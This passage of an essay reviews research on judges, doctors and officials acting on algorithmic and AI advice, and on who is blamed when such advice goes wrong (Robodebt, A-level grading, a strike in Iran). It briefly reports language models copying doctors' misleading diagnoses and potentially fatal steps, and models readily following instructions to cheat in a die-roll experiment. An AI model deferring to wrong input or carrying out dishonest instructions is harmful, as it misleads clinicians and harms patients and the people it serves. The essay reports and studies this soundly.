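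The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges' results probably can't be explained by other goals, such as caring more about preventing violence than missed court dates. The study can't show whether the advice helped, because every judge received it. Judges who did worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without its advice.

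The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and used the facts it had already counted in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the tool left out:

- Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were also more likely to release people whose files contained real warning signs, such as a threat to others.
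- Weaker judges required money more often. Better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.
- After a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. Better judges' rates barely changed.

In a survey, the better judges also gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court could therefore learn more from measuring its judges' results than from their CVs. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

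An algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, while the PSA did worse than judges in Dane County. The courts used different tools, and the researchers also made different comparisons. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while judges acting without it imposed bail in about 25%, so following its recommendations would have meant more bail and probably more unnecessary bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers held the release rate constant and tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. A tool can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if policymakers set the threshold in the wrong place.

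### A recommendation can protect the judge

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's rules to study recommendations separately from predictions. Officers there described each case to a judge by telephone and could mention whether a checklist rated the person's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same.

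Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk people without money bail. The law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points compared with the trend for high-risk people. Some of the rise may have come from judges considering ratings in more cases, because the law also required them to do so. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the other 20%. For people just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. This was a relative increase of 30% to 40%, because judges had rarely been lenient with this group.

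Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these people were low-risk, so new information can't easily explain the change.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for the judge. In her model, judges require money when they expect leniency to cost them more in blame. Let *p* be the chance that the person offends if released and *m* the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *j* the cost to the judge of jailing them. The judge requires money if:

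*p* × *m* > *q* × *j*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *m* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *j* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge requires money. If the judge can answer critics by pointing to an official recommendation, *m* might fall to 6. The expected loss from leniency is then only 1.2, and the judge releases the person without changing their mind about the risk.

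The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have thought they ought to respect it. Either way, whoever writes the recommendation can change decisions without telling the judge anything new about the person. The same mechanism could discourage leniency when the recommendation is to detain.

### Do judges rely on the advice too much?

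In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its use in sentencing and found, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that its recommendations influenced judges less over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised depending on an offender's age, marital status or employment, but they gave Black offenders longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool every time would have sent fewer people to prison but slightly increased reoffending.

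Judges may have noticed the tool's mistakes or drifted back to old habits once the reform was no longer new. The decline contrasts with Spatola's experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. An experienced judge already has a way of deciding sentences, whereas participants in an experiment may be learning the task and the tool together.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on judges, and they find no sign that judges rely on it too much. The first conclusion seems sound for the tools courts have used so far. They do not discuss Albright's study, but the increase she found, though large in relative terms, was only about five or six percentage points in borderline cases, similar to the shifts in Dane County and Utah.

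Their second conclusion is less secure. Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance, and an unchanged error rate could mean that the advice corrected some decisions and made about as many others worse. Researchers would need to measure the judges' resistance rate. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from American courts, and most of it concerns simple checklists that can't produce arguments for their recommendations.

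### Why judges reject what other officials approve

Judges can easily override an algorithm's recommendation. In Kentucky, a judge could do it with a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk". Spanish police and Virginia's pretrial officers face much tighter rules on overrides. Judges have no manager who counts their overrides, and Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score must not determine a sentence.

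Judges and policymakers also disagree about how much risk to accept. If a judge thinks a one-in-five chance of a missed court date doesn't justify jail, a more accurate estimate of that chance won't change the decision. This probably explains much of the disagreement in Utah, where judges imposed bail on most of the people the PSA would have released. Police officers and benefits clerks may have similar disagreements with their agencies, but they have less freedom to act on them.

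Judges do not seem to resist all advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges may readily defer to a familiar colleague in the courtroom while resisting a number from a checklist. If so, their independence from risk scores is weak evidence of how they would treat a system that writes like a good law clerk.

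### When the AI drafts the order

A language model can draft the judge's reasons as well as recommend a result. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion in a securities case contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate's order, which paused a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties and misquoted the law.

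Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October. An intern had used ChatGPT for research in Neals's case, against the judge's policy. In Wingate's case, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft. Both orders had gone out before the usual checks, and neither disclosed the use of AI. The lawyers caught the errors because they knew the cases and had clients who would pay them to look.

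Many people in court have no such lawyer. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen requirements. The files in their sample averaged about 55 pages, which would leave less than five seconds a page.

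The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% contained errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Human review in these cases was already close to rubber-stamping, without any AI.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether the file meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. They tested it on 66 law students. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest when they had to search through many documents.

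The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the assistant might help a hurried attorney more, though a hurried attorney might also be less likely to open the highlighted passages. The task suits this kind of help because the answer is usually somewhere in the file. Whether a creditor has documented who owned a debt is a much narrower question than whether a person should be released before trial.

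Judges will probably find it harder to depart from a drafted decision than from a score. The Dane County and Utah trials tested scores, so they can't settle this, but rejecting a score takes a few words, while rejecting a ten-page draft means writing another one. A draft also leaves out some facts, and a judge who reads it first may never learn them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges gave too much weight to the first figure they saw, or favoured evidence that confirmed an existing view. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a model's wrong recommendations.

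Judges have long worked from drafts by human clerks, and many rewrite them heavily. A judge can also check the claims in a draft, but can find very little to dispute in a risk score of 5. Checking takes time, though, and as models stop inventing quotations, bad drafts will have fewer obvious errors to alert the judge. A draft may cite real cases accurately and still omit a tenant's best argument.

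A court could reduce the risk by having judges record a provisional decision before they see a draft, or by giving them a draft for each side. It could measure the risk by giving judges the same simulated case and randomly assigning each judge one of two drafts that reach opposite results. If the judges' decisions followed the drafts they received, the court would know that the drafting system held much of the real authority.

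## What doctors do with AI recommendations

In medicine, as in court, a licensed human usually has to approve what an AI recommends, with rare exceptions such as a pilot program for prescriptions in Utah. Unlike a judge who jails someone, a doctor can often find out later whether they were right. Researchers can also test doctors on cases with established answers to measure how often they accept the AI's corrections (the adoption rate) and resist its mistakes (the resistance rate).

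### Questions with known answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

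The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. Their adoption rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate 64.6%, so they did not accept every AI recommendation.

The published counts also imply how CORA would have scored alone.

| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right afterwards |
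|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | **736** | **608** |

CORA was right in 644 decisions (473 + 171), or 87.5%. This is close to its 86.4% accuracy on the pool from which the researchers drew the questions, and it fits their remark that doctors with CORA's help were no more accurate than CORA.

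The doctors therefore did much better with the advice than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer. They caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors but rejected 67 of its right answers. Even if they had resisted all 48 wrong answers in the third row, they would have got 625 right, short of CORA's 644. Without resisting more wrong answers than they did, they would have needed to adopt about 85% of CORA's corrections to match it.

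The doctors and CORA were also wrong on the same decisions more often than chance would predict. Both were wrong on 44 decisions, and the doctors corrected none of those errors. If the two sets of errors had been independent, the number would have been about 27. The overlap was 1.6 times the expected number, well above the limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues suggested for hospitals choosing a model.

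The test favoured CORA in some ways. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, and answering a written question suits a language model better than examining a patient's rash. But CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers chose partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would leave doctors even fewer mistakes to catch.

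### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Doctors adopted CORA's correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one passage supported it, but in only 34.0% when they thought none did. When CORA's advice was wrong, doctors who had the right answer kept it in 92.0% of cases if no passage seemed to support the advice, but in only 34.8% if one did.

A cited passage can concern the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suspect that doctors often missed this. Developers add citations so that doctors can check the advice, but a doctor may see that a source is relevant and not check whether it supports the advice.

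This result is based on few answers. Doctors kept 23 of 25 answers when the cited passage didn't seem to support CORA's wrong answer, and 8 of 23 when it did. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors who were already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read the passage generously, in which case the citation didn't cause the mistake. An experiment could test whether citations cause mistakes by attaching supportive, irrelevant or no citations to both right and wrong answers.

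### An AI that may not advise the patient

Google's AMIE interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a "guardrailed" version that asks about symptoms and medical history but may not offer the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate AI component screens each message and rewrites any that contains such advice. After the interview, AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads the write-up and the draft message alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorizes the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

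Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario took place three times, with a different interviewer:

- AMIE
- a primary care doctor early in their career
- a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in many places works under a doctor's supervision

The human interviewers had to follow the same ban on advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a human or an AI had done the interview.

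AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. It also kept to the ban in 90.0% of interviews, compared with 71.7% for the early-career doctors. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A trial that timed both under the same conditions would be better evidence of the saving.

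The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They improved about 12 of the early-career doctors' diagnoses and 10 of the other group's. As with the hypothetical housing official, review helped more when the original recommendation was weaker.

Counting edits would have given an auditor too favorable an impression of the reviewers' work. The reviewers said about 40% of the sections in the notes needed changes that were probably clinically relevant. Some of their edits shortened AMIE's long notes by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, while others added advice to seek more urgent care. The reviewers might well have done better with practice, since the work was unfamiliar, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

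### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

In 2024 a trial led by Ethan Goh found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors. One suggested explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question a chatbot.

Some of the same researchers studied this in a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues). They gave 70 doctors the same written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them. The AI analysed each case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after forming their own.

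| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's output first had a clearer advantage of 8.9 points (plausible range 1.1 to 16). Neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone, whose score came from only 30 responses.

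Doctors did at least as well when the AI answered first, even though people tend to stick with the first answer they see. This AI was usually right, so sticking with its answer usually raised the score. The trial doesn't show that doctors who see the AI's answer first would be good at catching its mistakes.

The improvement since 2024 suggests that laying out the disagreements and the case against each diagnosis helps. But the doctors' experience with AI also differed between the trials. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

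### Doctors who steer the AI

The doctor may have influenced the AI when it went second. In this trial, the model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how doctors' notes affect the accuracy of AI diagnoses. They tested eight models, some at several settings, making 21 versions, on 61 published hospital cases. Each version diagnosed each case from the description alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and then with notes from a fictional doctor who had missed it.

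The expert's notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis, and the misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely. Some of the gain must come from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The loss from misleading notes varied widely between models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

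The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, which independent doctors had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Even the lower figures are worrying, because doctors most need a second opinion when they have made a dangerous mistake.

The simplest remedy is to have the AI answer from the case file before it sees the doctor's view, as CORA in effect did. If the doctor's notes are already in the file, other measures can help. Lopez and colleagues found that in the three models they tried, telling the model the doctor was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, although a hospital would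 have to pay for 20 answers and might lose some good but unusual suggestions.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

A doctor answering a multiple-choice question can only keep their answer or switch to another. In practice, a treatment plan combines tests, drugs, referrals and warnings, so the doctor can take some of the AI's suggestions and leave the rest.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) studied such plans using 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of doctors, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The researchers scored each plan on how many appropriate actions it included and how many inappropriate ones it avoided, giving serious errors much more weight.

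In the randomized part of the study, which took place in April 2026, 101 generalist doctors each handled two cases with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

The conversations with GPT-5.4 show part of the reason. Doctors who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. They often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's advice. The doctors therefore had something to add to the AI's advice, but they lost the benefit by leaving out too much of it.

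Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations, and they are hard to audit. If a doctor signs a plan without a necessary blood test, the plan doesn't show whether the AI never suggested the test or the doctor ignored the suggestion.

The scores may exaggerate the doctors' disadvantage. An automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and a busy doctor might not write down advice given aloud, such as to come back if the pain gets worse. The grader agreed well with human reviewers overall, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

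Another AI can do some of the reviewing. Review by a model from a different company raised plans' scores by an average of 2.6 points more than review by the model that wrote them. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and a weak one could make the result worse than the best single model's. These combinations improved the scores of written plans, but an AI reviewer can't examine the patient or take responsibility for the treatment.

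### Results from working clinics

Most of this evidence comes from written cases and actors, but researchers have also tested AI advice with real patients. The largest of these trials took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The staff who see patients there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, reads their notes as they type and shows a red alert if it detects a potentially harmful mistake.

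Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the tool and said she would have missed the sign on any other day. An earlier study by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda Health, OpenAI and the county government, covered 39,849 visits. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* gives the study's main results as 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

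The randomized trial was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

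Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the tool, but they were rating written records, which the tool may have improved more than the care itself. The trial found no clear change in how appropriately officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or drugs for malaria. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

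The clinical officers did not automatically accept the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some officers may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Even so, the tool's effect on patients probably depended as much on getting officers to act on good alerts as on the quality of the alerts.

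A smaller study better shows what doctors can contribute. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The patient's doctor received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers didn't show to the doctor or patient. Another doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety.

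AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plan was whose found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient after AMIE had taken a history. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care.

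### Which features of review helped

The AI should answer before it sees the doctor's opinion, because otherwise its agreement is little evidence that the doctor is right. The case for making the doctor answer first is weaker. Doing so didn't improve scores in Everett and colleagues' trial, although a hospital still needs unaided first answers in a sample of cases to measure how often doctors adopt or resist the AI's recommendations.

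Showing doctors a list of disagreements, with the arguments against each diagnosis, seems to have helped. Citations helped doctors accept good advice but may also have made bad advice harder to reject. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn the doctor when the search found little, or that distinguish sources that prove the answer from sources that only cover the same subject.

None of these trials randomly gave some doctors more time than others, so they can't show how much time good review needs. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case. In Nairobi, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, but the clinical officer also had to question and examine the patient in that time, so a layout that works for written cases may fail there.

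Doctors did not reliably improve on the AI's advice when they were free to edit it, chat with the AI or ignore its alerts. A form that required them to accept or reject each suggestion would at least make omissions visible, but it would take time and could encourage doctors to tick every box. The Boston results also suggest giving doctors the narrower task of checking whether the particular patient can afford the plan and carry it out.

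## Who answers when the advice is wrong

If an AI recommends the wrong treatment or a mistaken eviction, the person who signed the decision is the obvious one to blame. Blaming them is fair if they had the file, enough time to read it and the power to refuse. But the people who bought the software, set its thresholds or decided how many cases an official must clear in a day may have had far more control over the mistake. They can escape attention because everyone blames the official, because they themselves blame the software, or because their institution has arranged things so that nobody is clearly responsible.

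### Blaming the nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

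The pilots could have saved the plane, so they bore some responsibility. But Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, and the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. American news coverage still focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilots could have failed.

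Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public. An official who signs AI recommendations is easier to blame, because they had the file, even if nobody gave them time to read it, and the missed warning will look obvious after a disaster.

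A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may turn out to be a case of this kind. It killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The public accounts of what went wrong come from people with different knowledge and interests:

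- **Press reports**, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).
- **Palantir** denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- **Anthropic's chief executive**, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported that Amodei didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.
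- **The Pentagon** had not released its findings by 26 November.

These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still pass an outdated description of a building to the person who approves the strike. Amodei's remark is about formal authority and doesn't address whether the person who approved the target could have known it was a school. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams presumably worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

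To judge whoever approved the strike fairly, investigators would need to establish how old the imagery was, whether the warnings reached that person, how long they had to decide and what the software showed them. If the Pentagon disciplines that person without publishing any of this, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the officer was careless or was blamed for a failure they had little control over.

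### Blaming the machine

Because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled England's 2020 A-level exams, which decide most university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to fit most of these rankings to each school's results from earlier years. A brilliant pupil at a school that rarely produced top grades could therefore miss out on one, whatever grade the teacher had estimated.

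When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested, and four days later the government went back to the teachers' grades. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

But the algorithm had done roughly what ministers wanted. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep national results similar to earlier years'. Teachers' estimates were generally generous, so Ofqual had to lower a great many of them to meet that aim. Johnson's phrase made a policy choice sound like a malfunction, much as "following the science" had made ministers' choices about the pandemic sound like scientific findings.

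Ofqual was responsible for some of the unfairness too. For example, it relied more on teachers' estimates for very small classes, which helped private schools because they have more of them. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political errors in deciding which values should take priority. The treatment of small classes was largely an administrative choice, while holding down national results at the expense of individual pupils was a political one.

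The consequences didn't follow that division. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater. Williamson, who had set the aim, kept his job for another year.

### When an institution hides its own part

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then tells the teachers that the committee decided. They call this agency laundering. An institution launders its agency when five conditions hold:

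1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives a person, process or machine a part in causing what happens there.
3. It presents that person, process or machine as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. By doing so, it hides how far it caused the result itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of its own reasons.

Delegation alone doesn't meet these conditions. If the department head had set up the committee because she sincerely wanted her colleagues to decide, she would owe them an explanation only for setting it up, even if she had guessed what they would decide.

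Houston's school district met all five, according to Rubel and colleagues. It used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective. The district refused to correct individual scores, because changing one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of everyone. It defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that didn't answer the teachers' complaint, since a pupil's progress depends on much more than one teacher.

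The same analysis applies to the defence that nobody could have predicted what an AI system would do, which is likely to become more common as systems become more capable. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in such cases nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether these "responsibility gaps" exist, but they warn that claiming such a gap can itself be a way to launder agency. A developer who couldn't predict what a system would do can still explain why they sold it to decide evictions.

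### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government hiding its part in automated decisions, although the software did little more than division. From 2015, the Department of Human Services checked benefit recipients' reported earnings against tax records. The law based benefits on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

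Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while receiving benefits for the other half. Their A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and demand money back.

Officials had used averaging before, but sparingly. They had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers when necessary. Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes described the results in an overview that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. Only about 40% of people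 in the 2015 pilots got in touch, so it could expect to raise debts by default against most of the others. It asked people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

An estimated 433,000 people received false debts totalling A$1.73 billion, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026) that the benefits agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

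The scheme closely fits the definition of agency laundering. The government was responsible for deciding who owed it money, and it gave that job to an automated process. Its proposal to Cabinet falsely stated that the process would not change how officials assessed income. Because the department made recipients disprove each debt, the debt looked like the result of their failure to answer, and nobody in government had to defend the averaging.

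People did the most important concealing. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The Cabinet proposal avoided this problem by not mentioning averaging. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme was lawful after an official had misled the investigation. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its own chief legal adviser had found fault with it. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that the government has since cancelled or repaid most of the debts, but that this doesn't compensate people for the stress.

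It took much longer to establish which individuals were responsible. In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector found that decision flawed because the commission's head had a conflict of interest, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) eventually found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

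The investigators cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development when he was social services minister and later became prime minister. They attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because important admissions made during the investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

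Both findings of corruption concern lying about the scheme, not building or running it. This is partly because the investigation covered only specific events, but it is also easier to hold one person responsible for deceit than for a bad system that many people helped create. Robodebt also gives reason to doubt that taking officials out of routine decisions will make responsibility obvious. The department removed most of the human reviewers, yet establishing who had misled whom still took more than a decade.

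### Experiments on delegation and blame

In 2012, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else decide. In a group of four, one participant could divide money fairly, giving everyone five points, or unfairly, giving nine points each to themselves and a second participant and one each to the other two. The first participant could also leave the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then pay to take points away from the rest of the group.

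After an unfair division, the losers mostly punished whoever had made the final choice, so participants who had delegated it largely escaped punishment. Many seem to have expected this, since more than half delegated when punishment was possible but fewer than a fifth did when it wasn't. A minister who leaves an unpopular decision to an official might gain the same protection. The experiment is less informative about delegating to an AI, because the losers punished people by taking points from them, which they couldn't do to software.

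Delegating to a machine may also make people less honest. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, participants saw die rolls and earned more by reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, about three-quarters were honest. When they only had to set the machine's dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

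The dial let people get a dishonest result without asking for a lie. Similarly, a housing director could cause wrongful evictions without ordering any, by telling an AI to recover as much unpaid rent as possible. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, and a die game is very different from a housing office. Still, the experiments suggest that an investigator should look at the goals people gave a system as well as its individual decisions.

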